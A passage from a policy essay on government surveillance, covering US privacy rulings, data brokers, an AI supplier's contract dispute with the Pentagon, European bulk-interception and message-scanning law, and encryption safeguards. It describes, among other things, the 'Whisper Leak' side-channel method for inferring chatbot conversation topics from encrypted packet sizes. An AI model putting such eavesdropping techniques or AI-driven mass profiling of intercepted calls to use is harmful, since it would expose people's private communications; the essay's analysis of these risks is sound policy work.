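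Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. He reasoned that the location records were Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export or delete them and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised access. Most email users can do much the same with their messages, so this approach might protect email at least as well as Kagan's does.

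In dissent, Justice Alito complained that the Court had not made clear which records now need a warrant. He asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and noted that the Court's precedents still leave bank records unprotected. He also thought the ruling was pointless for Chatrie, since police had relied on the warrant in good faith and courts would therefore probably admit the evidence anyway.

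Google now keeps location histories on users' devices and says it can no longer answer requests like the one in *Chatrie*. Companies still store most email on their servers, so future disputes over mass searches may well be about messages.

The ruling does less to limit the Section 702 archive because it concerned police obtaining records from a company. It does not address whether an agency conducts a new search when it looks through communications it already lawfully holds. But Kagan's worry about a "virtual panopticon", in which officials can pick whichever moments of a person's life they want to see, applies at least as well to an archive the government owns.

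### Buying what the government can't demand

Data brokers collect information from apps and other companies and sell it, including to government agencies. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing that they might otherwise need a court order to obtain. The groups that opposed renewal through the defence bill also want Congress to close this "data broker loophole".

According to Just Security, agencies buy mostly metadata, while foreign-intelligence programmes routinely capture the content of conversations. Brokers are therefore unlikely to sell the sisters' calls, but they may sell information that makes those calls easier to understand. For example, a location history showing where a phone spends each night may reveal whose it is.

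*Chatrie* doesn't clearly cover government purchases of location records. Kagan's opinion says at one point that police intrude on people's privacy when they "demand" location records, and at another that they conduct a search when they "acquire" them. An agency that buys records acquires them without demanding anything, so government lawyers can cite the first wording to argue that a purchase isn't a search, and privacy advocates can cite the second to argue that it is.

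Congress could settle the question itself. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying several kinds of data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The 2023 version of the broader Government Surveillance Reform Act combined limits on purchases with a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches and similar restrictions on searching data collected under Executive Order 12333. That breadth is useful because an agency facing a strict rule on one source of data will tend to turn to another. The Brennan Center supports the bill, but Just Security notes that lawmakers would still have to deal separately with the use of language models on Americans' data.

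Opponents of a ban on purchases say it makes little sense to keep the FBI from buying what advertisers and foreign governments can buy. Unlike advertisers, however, the FBI can arrest people. The objection is a better argument for restricting what brokers may sell, which would protect people from every buyer.

### Suppliers' contract terms

Agencies often depend on private companies for the most capable language models, so a company can try to limit surveillance through its contracts. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its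 AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued at the time that the law had not caught up with AI. He pointed out that the government can legally buy scattered records about Americans, and that a model can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to follow the law doesn't prevent this if the law allows it.

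The Pentagon mainly argues that it shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). There is also a democratic case for its position, since voters can remove a government and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses Anthropic's management. A company that can forbid surveillance could also forbid something the public wants. However, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else, and the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies in May. The dispute is therefore also about whether the Pentagon may penalise a company for refusing.

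The courts have given different answers. In August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,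 expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even if Anthropic wins, its ban may cover less than its wording suggests. According to Just Security, the government doesn't regard Section 702 or overseas bulk collection as mass domestic surveillance, because these programmes don't target Americans. An official could therefore accept a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and still ask Claude to search the Ohio sister's calls. To prevent that, the contract would have to explicitly mention incidentally collected communications and purchased data. A ban that protects only Americans would also leave the sister in Lyon unprotected.

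A supplier has to discover a violation before it can enforce its terms. Microsoft acted against the Israeli defence ministry only after journalists reported on the archive of Palestinian calls. A company may know even less about what happens on a classified network. The people whose calls an agency searches usually can't enforce the contract, because they aren't parties to it and probably don't know about the search.

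Contract terms can still be useful while Congress is undecided. A company can adopt them in weeks, and they can forbid uses that are legal. If several leading suppliers insisted on the same well-defined terms, an agency would have to use a weaker model or none. But that requires companies to jointly turn down government work, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has given them a reason not to.

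## European law on bulk interception and message scanning

European human rights law protects everyone's private life from state interference, whereas American law mostly depends on whether an official has searched for an American. Under the European rules, collecting a call is interference even if nobody listens to it. A government can justify the interference only if clear public rules authorise it, it serves a legitimate aim such as national security, and it is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

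Two courts apply this test. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including Britain. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law for the 27 member states. Neither court has power over the NSA. But if Britain's GCHQ intercepted the sisters' call, even the sister in Ohio could rely on the Convention. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Strasbourg court held that the Convention protects people abroad whose communications British agencies intercept.

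### Safeguards from start to finish

After the Snowden leaks, journalists and campaign groups challenged GCHQ's bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights refused to ban the practice. It called bulk interception "a valuable technological capacity" for identifying new threats, as 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2021) reports. But it required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning protections throughout the process. The court divided the process into four stages and held that the interference with privacy grows as a communication moves through them.

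| Stage | What happens | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Interception and initial retention | The agency taps a cable and discards some of the traffic | A body independent of the government approves the operation's purpose and scope in advance |
| Selection | Mostly automated searches pick out communications, using an email address or a more complex query | The approval covers the types of search term; terms tied to an identifiable person need a recorded reason and internal approval |
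| Examination | An analyst reads or listens | Rules limit what analysts may examine and why |
| Retention, use and sharing | The agency writes reports and passes material to others | Rules limit storage and sharing, and require deletion |

An independent authority must supervise the whole process of bulk interception, and people must be able to challenge it afterwards, even if nobody has told them that an agency intercepted their messages. Unlike with an ordinary wiretap, the agency doesn't need reasonable suspicion about each person.

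The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's old bulk interception system because a minister approved the warrants, the applications didn't list categories of search term, and terms tied to a particular person didn't need prior internal approval. The court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), reports that the judges were unanimous on this but accepted, by 12 votes to 5, Britain's rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies. As Voorhoof (2021) explains, the old system also violated journalists' right to protect their sources. The court wanted a judge or another independent body to approve search terms connected to a journalist.

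Some critics thought the judgment too weak. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that the court no longer treats access to data as "a separate and further interference". This could matter a great deal for an archive that software can search with little effort. An agency would have to justify each new search if every access counted separately, but if access is just a later stage of one continuous process, the agency can more easily present thousands of searches as parts of an already approved operation.

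### Where a language model fits

The court assumed that software would select communications and people would read them, but a language model can do both. When it picks out calls about a given subject, it performs the second stage, selection. When it goes through ten years of someone's calls and writes a profile, it does most of an analyst's work in the third stage. An agency would have an incentive to call the profiling selection too, because selection has lighter safeguards.

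Lawyers can draw several arguments against that from the judgment. The court held that the need for safeguards is highest when information about a particular person is analysed, or when an analyst examines the content. Software that writes a profile of someone is analysing information about a particular person, even if nobody opens the profile. The court also held that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards, and that stored data can interfere with privacy even if only a computer can make it intelligible. This offers more protection than the American surveillance court's view that labelling and organising calls isn't a query. But the judges weren't ruling on language models, so this is only an argument from their reasoning.

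The safeguard for search terms fits language models less well. The extra check on terms tied to a person may not apply to an open question that names nobody, and the American rules have the same gap.

### Software that analyses everyone's metadata

The EU Court of Justice has ruled more directly on automated analysis. A French law let the authorities require phone and internet companies to run software that searched all their customers' traffic and location data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The software didn't analyze content, and at first it didn't identify anyone to the authorities.

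In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that this analysis was a particularly serious interference, whether or not the authorities later collected data on the people it flagged. Under EU law, this rules out the argument that automated analysis is intrusive only once someone sees the result.

The court still allowed such analysis under strict conditions. The country must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and the analysis may last only as long as strictly necessary. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision and stop the programme. The software's criteria must be specific and reliable, and can't rest solely on sensitive facts such as religion or political opinions. Before the authorities act against anyone the software flags, a person must re-examine the result.

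Using a language model to find suspicious conversations would make the condition about criteria hard to meet. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about air passengers' data, the same court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. It also worried that nobody might be able to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger, making the flag hard to challenge. A model that stays unchanged after training doesn't change its own criteria, but people still might not be able to tell why it flagged a conversation.

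*La Quadrature du Net* leaves a large gap, however, because a government can avoid the stricter EU court by intercepting communications itself. The court could apply EU law because France made companies run the software. If an intelligence agency taps a cable with its own equipment, the same EU privacy rules don't apply, and the agency is bound by national law and the Convention instead.

### Weakening encryption for everyone

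Russian law required messaging services to store users' messages for up to six months and give the security services the means to decrypt them. In 2017 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, demanded that Telegram help it decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't do this without weakening encryption for all its users.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the Strasbourg court also found it disproportionate to require a service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, because this risks forcing the service to weaken encryption for everyone, even if the police want only a few people's messages. Russia had left the Convention in 2022, so the judgment had little practical effect there, but it guides courts in the remaining countries.

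The ruling's implications are less clear for client-side scanning, which checks a message on the user's device before encryption. A government could argue that such scanning leaves the encryption intact. Opponents could reply that it still exposes every user to find a few offenders, which was the court's main objection to the Russian law.

### Europe's scanning law lapses and returns

EU law generally forbids companies to inspect private messages. According to the digital rights group EFF, companies have been able to scan messages voluntarily only under a temporary exemption, which the EU introduced in 2021 so that they could keep looking for child sexual abuse material.

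In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law under which a court or an independent administrative authority could order a service to scan its users' messages, including encrypted ones. An order could last up to 24 months for images, or 12 for grooming. The proposal also required services to assess how offenders might misuse them and to reduce that risk, for instance by checking users' ages (Verfassungsblog, 2022). *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

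eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* reports that Parliament rejected an extension of the temporary exemption by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, and the exemption lapsed after 3 April. The member states revived it in the summer through a procedure in which blocking the extension required 361 votes, a majority of all members and not just of those voting. On 9 July, 314 members voted against the extension, 276 voted for it and 17 abstained, according to TechSpot's *The EU just revived a law that lets Meta and Google scan*, so the extension survived.

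Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reports that Parliament left end-to-end encrypted chats out of the revived exemption that allows message scanning. Member states approved the exemption on 23 July, and it lasts until 3 April 2028. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan under these rules.

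### The negotiations on a permanent law

Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, are still negotiating the permanent law. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the main dispute as whether companies may scan all their users voluntarily or must scan only suspects. The positions below come mostly from a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises.

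| | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages? | Potentially any user's | Specific users' |
| Who decides? | The company | A judge |
| What may software look for? | At least nine countries want known images, new images and grooming; some others want less | Known images only |

Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that talks on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats. According to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), a Swedish campaigner's summary of a Council note, the Irish presidency had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders. Some governments opposed targeting specific users, while others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

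The three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law, but a paper leaked on 1 December has put that in doubt. Reuter reports that the Irish presidency proposes that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning.

The negotiators are also discussing whether to combine voluntary scanning with broader scanning orders. Konstantin Macher, of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft, told Reuter that having both is no compromise if the dispute is over whether to use mass surveillance or targeted measures. The combination would revive part of what the Commission proposed in 2022.

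EU ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their negotiating position. Reuters' article that day doesn't report a decision. The next negotiating round is on 8 December, and if it fails, the temporary exemption continues.

### The child-protection case

Child sexual abuse usually happens in private, and many children tell nobody. Parliament's proposal requires a suspect before scanning begins, and a judge can't authorise a search of someone's messages if nobody has reason to suspect them. Supporters of wider scanning argue that suspects are often discovered only through scanning.

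Reporting depends heavily on scanning, as an earlier lapse showed. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, and Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children counted 58% fewer EU-related reports over the next 18 weeks. Other sources didn't quickly replace the missing reports, but the drop doesn't measure how many children went without help, since many reports don't describe a crime.

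Matching known images of child abuse is the easiest kind of scanning to defend. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, argues that the technology works, is already in use and preserves privacy. It can also spare victims, some of them now adults, from having pictures of their abuse circulate for years.

A database of known images contains only images of abuse that somebody has already discovered. A new image may show a child who still lives with the abuser, and detecting grooming might stop abuse before it happens. A coalition of children's rights groups therefore wants companies to be able to look for all forms of child sexual abuse, and France and Hungary have said that including grooming is a red line. Children's organisations called letting the exemption lapse "irresponsible", according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026).

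The Commission adds that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning throughout the EU, which a permanent law could fix. Spain offered weaker evidence when it told other governments that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If those groups could find the videos, TikTok probably could too, without scanning private messages.

Even supporters disagree about the best law. In December 2025 Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible, said he preferred Parliament's position to the Council's, which he called "a compromise of a compromise of a compromise". TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that he still liked the Commission's original proposal best.

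### The privacy case

Critics object that message scanning covers people whom nobody suspects. Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, argues in a statement to the German parliament that scanning is more invasive than general metadata retention because it covers what people wrote. The EU Court of Justice has repeatedly restricted metadata retention, and in *Schrems* (2015) it held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. Supporters can answer that with message scanning, authorities see only what companies report. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, nevertheless expects courts to strike down any law that permits mass surveillance.

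The scanning is voluntary only for the company, so the label doesn't help users. The president of the German Bar Association wants scanning limited to known material and to individual suspects, on a judge's order, with lawyer-client conversations protected. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* objects that people who know little about technology may not realise that an unencrypted private chat can be scanned.

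The scanning software also makes mistakes, and Germany's data protection commissioner, the BfDI, warns that these will put many innocent people under suspicion. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, argues that false and irrelevant reports overwhelm the police and that some reports criminalise minors. He thinks targeted investigations and reports from users work better. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

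Services may also feel pressure to scan without an order. EFF points to the Council's plan to make them take "all reasonable mitigation measures" against abuse. A company that fears a penalty might decide that scanning is the safest way to comply.

Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate, even though companies have been scanning messages under the exemption for most of the past five years. This is perhaps the most damaging point for the Council, because European law requires governments to justify the interference, so the lack of an answer counts against making the exemption permanent.

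The case for scanning is much stronger for known images than for conversations, because image matching produces very few false matches and doesn't have to interpret what people write. A law could allow image matching for all users but require a judge's order before software scans a conversation. Governments that want voluntary scanning limited to known material are already close to supporting the first of these rules.

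### Exemptions for intelligence agencies

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. The Act's requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight of high-risk systems therefore don't cover an agency's analysis of intercepted calls when it is done only for national security. The Act can apply if police use the same software to investigate ordinary crime. The exemption exists partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

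The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced the British interception law that the European Court of Human Rights ruled against. A judicial commissioner must now approve a minister's bulk interception warrant, and an agency generally needs a further warrant to select for examination the content of a person's communications if that person is known to be in the British Islands. These rules control which communications an agency may examine and for what purpose. They restrict the agency's software much less, so switching from keyword search to a language model doesn't by itself require a new warrant.

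British data protection law restricts intelligence agencies from relying solely on automated processing to make decisions that significantly affect someone. But the restriction doesn't apply if the law authorises the decision, and the agencies can claim an exemption where national security requires it. Privacy International concludes that British agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", which understates the role of warrants, the independent commissioner and the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. Still, an agency could satisfy every warrant requirement without publishing, or even measuring, its model's error rate on calls.

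## Encryption and other technical safeguards

Technical safeguards try to make monitoring impossible or expensive rather than forbid it. A useful way to judge one is by which stage of monitoring it makes expensive again, and for whom, because a measure that stops a county jail may hardly slow the NSA.

### What end-to-end encryption hides

When the sisters in Ohio and Lyon use an ordinary phone line, their phone companies can listen to the call. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which only the two phones can undo. Each phone creates a secret key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends to the other. Each phone then combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret number. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys can't feasibly calculate this number. The phones encrypt the call with keys made from that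 number. The app company carries the call but can't decrypt it, so it can't hand over a readable copy even if a court orders it to.

End-to-end encryption makes access to the content of calls and messages expensive again, even for rich agencies, because they usually have to break into phones one target at a time.

American police regularly fail to get past encryption. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that they encountered encryption in 229 state wiretaps in 2025 and couldn't decipher the messages in 217 of them. In federal cases, they encountered it in 296 wiretaps and failed in 269. The combined failure rate was 93%. The 525 wiretaps were 30% of all those judges authorised, or 37% of those for which prosecutors submitted data.

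The figures don't show how many investigations failed because of encryption, since police may still have heard ordinary calls on the same tap. They also exclude taps that police never requested because they expected encryption. Authorised wiretaps have fallen by 58% since 2015, nearly all of it in drug cases, but the published numbers can't show how much encryption contributed.

Judges had approved all 486 of the wiretaps that encryption defeated. The main complaint against encryption is that it protects suspects as much as everyone else, whereas a shortage of people to listen to calls protects suspects less.

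### What it leaves open

An encrypted app still has to deliver the call, so the company that runs it can see the metadata. Signal is designed to keep almost none of it, but other companies keep more. Phones may also copy message histories to a cloud service that holds the encryption keys. Apple and WhatsApp offer backups that only the user can decrypt, but users have generally had to turn that protection on, and one person's settings don't protect the copy on the other person's phone. Ordinary email has even less protection because the company at each end can read it, although it is usually encrypted as it travels between them.

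A newer gap comes from the AI assistants that Apple and Google are building into their phones, which can read what is on the screen, including messages the phone has just decrypted. If an uncle asks one to summarise the family chat, the text may go to a company's servers, and everyone else in the chat then loses the protection of encryption without having agreed to it. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, calls these assistants an existential threat to Signal, which she runs. The app will now restrict screenshots on iOS 27 and on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen.

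*Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026) describes gaps in Signal's block on AI assistants. The block is on by default, but any member of a chat can turn it off. An assistant may still gain access through the accessibility functions that help disabled people use a phone, and Signal can't yet offer comparable protection on Macs. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give app developers a simple way to refuse assistants access. An assistant that works entirely on the phone and keeps nothing would do much less damage, because it wouldn't create a second copy for an agency to demand.

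### Guessing a topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of what people send. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed how much these can reveal about conversations with chatbots. The chatbot's company can read these conversations, but encryption is supposed to protect them from anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or a government. Many chatbots send their answers a word or so at a time. Each encrypted packet is as long as the text inside it plus a fixed amount, so an eavesdropper can see the length of each piece of the answer and the pauses between pieces.

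McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only lengths and pauses. They projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, a classifier would find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models.

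That would avoid the flood of false positives that usually spoils a search for rare targets. But the projection is fragile. For several models, the share of correct flags drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 innocent test conversations would produce exactly that drop. So "100%" appears to mean no false alarms in a test of roughly that size, and a single one would have cut it to under 5%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projection conservatively, and they tested only one topic. But the one model they studied with more data became easier to attack, and a government could collect far more than they did.

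OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. In a test on one model, this lowered a classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. Providers can also send several words at once or mix in fake packets, though fake packets typically double or triple the traffic. None of the tested fixes hides the pattern completely. Some companies declined to act or never replied.

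The attack doesn't directly apply to the sisters' texts, which arrive whole, but calls can leak in a similar way. In 2008 the computer scientist Charles Wright and colleagues recognised particular phrases in encrypted internet calls, because the software used more data for some sounds than for others. Sending sound at a constant rate removes that clue.

### Messages recorded now and read later

An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and may be able to decrypt it later. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to newer encryption immediately. It warned that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt once they can (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The agency said AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting systems now in use. It didn't identify the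 companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public or affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods.

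The date of a call now matters for the sisters because updating an app protects new calls but can't re-encrypt a copy that an agency has already recorded. If the phones agreed on their keys by a method that turns out to be weak, whoever learns to break it can work out the keys and play the call. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, sensibly advise people to keep their software up to date, but this can't help with old messages.

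Old messages are safer if they were sent with post-quantum encryption. Signal introduced it in 2023, and AppleInsider's *Where and how Apple has already implemented post quantum encryption* (2026) reports that Apple has been adding it to services such as iMessage for years, though not everywhere. The NSA's urgency surprised Schneier, who points out that the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Signal and Apple partly deal with this by combining old and new methods, so that an attacker has to break both.

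Cheap AI review makes stored encrypted calls more valuable, because an agency that cracked ten years of them could start transcribing the same day. Modern apps change their keys often, so an agency might have to repeat its attack for every conversation, and people's privacy would then depend largely on the cost of each attack. Nearly everyone would still be safe if each one cost $10,000, but hardly anyone would be if the cost fell to one cent.

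### Making each message expensive to open

Some cryptographers have proposed encryption that is deliberately expensive, but not impossible, for police to break. The aim is to let police open a suspect's messages with effort while keeping everyone else's out of reach. The cost of human listeners used to impose roughly the same limit.

In 1995, Adi Shamir suggested partial key escrow, in which the government receives part of each key and has to guess the rest. The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, did something similar in the 1990s, when American rules limited the strength of encryption that companies could sell abroad. It used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, leaving 40 to guess. Forty bits have about 1.1 trillion possible values. A machine that tries a million values a second needs about six days, on average, to find the right one, while one that tries a billion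 a second needs about nine minutes. If the faster machine costs $2 an hour to run, opening a message costs about 30 cents, and opening ten million costs about $3 million.

Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser pointed out another danger in 1997, which they called early recovery. Under some partial escrow schemes, an agency could do the slow guessing for the whole population's keys before it received the escrowed parts, then open everything at once when a new government released them. Bellare and Goldwasser designed a scheme that prevents this.

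In translucent cryptography, which Bellare and Ronald Rivest proposed in 1996, access depends on chance instead of computing effort. The government can open each message with a fixed probability *p*, which Congress might set, and cannot open the rest. If *p* is 0.4, a wiretap that records 100 conversations yields about 40. This might be tolerable for a wiretap, but it wouldn't protect an archive, because an agency holding ten million calls could open about four million of them with almost no extra effort. Even if *p* were lowered to 0.01, someone who makes 300 calls a year would have a 95% chance that the agency could open at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). One random call might be useless to a detective but still useful to an official looking for an embarrassing secret.

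*Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018), by Charles Wright and Mayank Varia, proposes using cost to limit surveillance. The title refers to the part of a car that gives way in a crash. An app would build two kinds of mathematical puzzle into its encryption. An agency would have to solve the first, at a cost of $100 million to several billion dollars, before it could read any message. It would then have to solve a separate puzzle for each message, at $1,000 to $1 million each. Nobody would hold spare keys that a thief could steal, and the cost of the first puzzle would keep out criminals.

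Opening *N* messages costs *N* × *c* plus the entry fee, where *c* is the cost of opening one message. The table omits the entry fee, sets *c* at $1,000 and assumes that the cost of computing halves every two and a half years.

| What the agency opens | Now | In 10 years | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | $1,000 | $62.50 | $0.98 |
| 200 messages from one suspect | $200,000 | $12,500 | $195 |
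| Ten million archived calls | $10 billion | $625 million | $9.8 million |
| One message from each of 340 million Americans | $340 billion | $21 billion | $332 million |

In the first column, the scheme works as Wright and Varia intended. Decrypting two hundred messages costs about as much as two average American wiretaps, while decrypting the whole archive would exceed almost any budget. The scheme also blocks semantic search, since software can't index calls that are still encrypted. The agency has to choose its targets from metadata or other evidence, as it did when it had too few listeners.

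The falling prices in the later columns are a problem because designers can make the puzzles harder each year only for new messages. An agency that stores today's messages can wait until solving their puzzles is cheaper, so the scheme postpones mass reading for a generation but doesn't prevent it. The price could also fall suddenly if somebody found a shortcut. The entry puzzle relies on a mathematical problem staying hard, and the December announcements suggest that AI may make such assumptions less reliable.

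Even now, a price of $1,000 a message does not protect everyone. A state willing to spend $1 billion a year could, once it had paid the entry fee, open a million messages, or 100 from each of 10,000 journalists and organisers. A small police force with a warrant for a murder suspect's phone could never afford the entry fee. Because the puzzle limits access only by ability to pay, it favours a rich dictatorship over a county sheriff. Lower prices would make access easier for both.

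### Checking messages before encryption

Client-side scanning leaves the encryption alone and inspects messages on the user's own device. It usually works like this:

1. The app company installs software on every phone, with a list of digital fingerprints of forbidden pictures or a classifier that recognises certain content.
2. When someone attaches a picture or writes a message, the software checks it before the app encrypts it.
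3. If the software finds a match, the phone blocks the message, warns the user or sends a report to the company.
4. Staff examine the report and may pass it to the police.

Whether scanning on a phone counts as surveillance depends largely on whether the phone reports what it finds. Software that blurs a nude picture on a child's screen without reporting it protects the child, but if it sends reports, it is monitoring the child for somebody else.

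In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find and report known child abuse images among photos uploaded to iCloud. It would compare photos only with fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. Apple's staff would learn nothing about an account's pictures until about 30 had matched, and would then check them before reporting anyone. The best case for scanning on the phone is that end-to-end encryption prevents a company from scanning on its own servers, but a narrow check like Apple's could still find abuse images while revealing nothing about other pictures. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm, argued in 2022 that companies could make such scanning safe in many situations, though they acknowledged that it needed more work.

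Fourteen security researchers argued against client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They regard it as bulk interception on the phone, because it inspects the messages of people who are not suspected of anything. They consider it worse than server scanning in one respect, because software on the phone could reach everything stored there, while a server receives only what the user sends to it.

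Their second objection is that a government could search for other images, such as protest posters, just by having their fingerprints added to the list. The matching software works as well on posters as on abuse images, and users can't tell from the fingerprints which images they match. Apple promised to refuse such demands and designed its two-jurisdiction rule to make them harder to carry out, but a company's promise protects users less than a system that makes compliance impossible.

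Abelson and colleagues also argue that the scanner would be easy to attack because everyone has a copy. Offenders can alter a picture until the scanner no longer matches it, and a malicious person can make an innocent picture that triggers a false match. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers found Apple's matching software already on its devices, and they soon produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was an earlier version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. Apple postponed the system that September and abandoned it in 2022.

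Client-side scanning also removes the expense that otherwise limits access to messages. Each user's own phone does the checking, so the government pays nothing extra to scan another billion messages. It only has to get the software installed once, through law or pressure. After that, an update could replace the list of image fingerprints with a small language model that interprets text. That possibility gives even people who accept image matching reason to worry, and it is one reason the negotiations over the EU's scanning law are so bitter.

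### Controls on an archive that already exists

Encryption comes too late for calls that an agency can already play. The remaining safeguards apply to what the agency does with them.

The simplest is a log of every search. Officials could edit an ordinary log to hide an abuse, so engineers make logs tamper-evident by chaining the entries together. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

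fingerprint of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint and every later one change. An outside body, such as a court, can detect the change by keeping only the latest fingerprint. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed that American judges use related techniques to publish proof that secret surveillance orders exist and follow the rules, without revealing whom they concern.

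A chained log proves that nobody changed the entries, but it can't show a search that bypassed it. The FBI's "filtering" tool would have defeated such a log, because staff could use the tool without recording a reason. A stronger design encrypts the archive and splits the key between the agency and a court, so that the software can't open a call until the court's computer has recorded the request. This makes selecting calls slower for everyone in the agency, including its director. Splitting the key doesn't establish whether the recorded reason was a good one.

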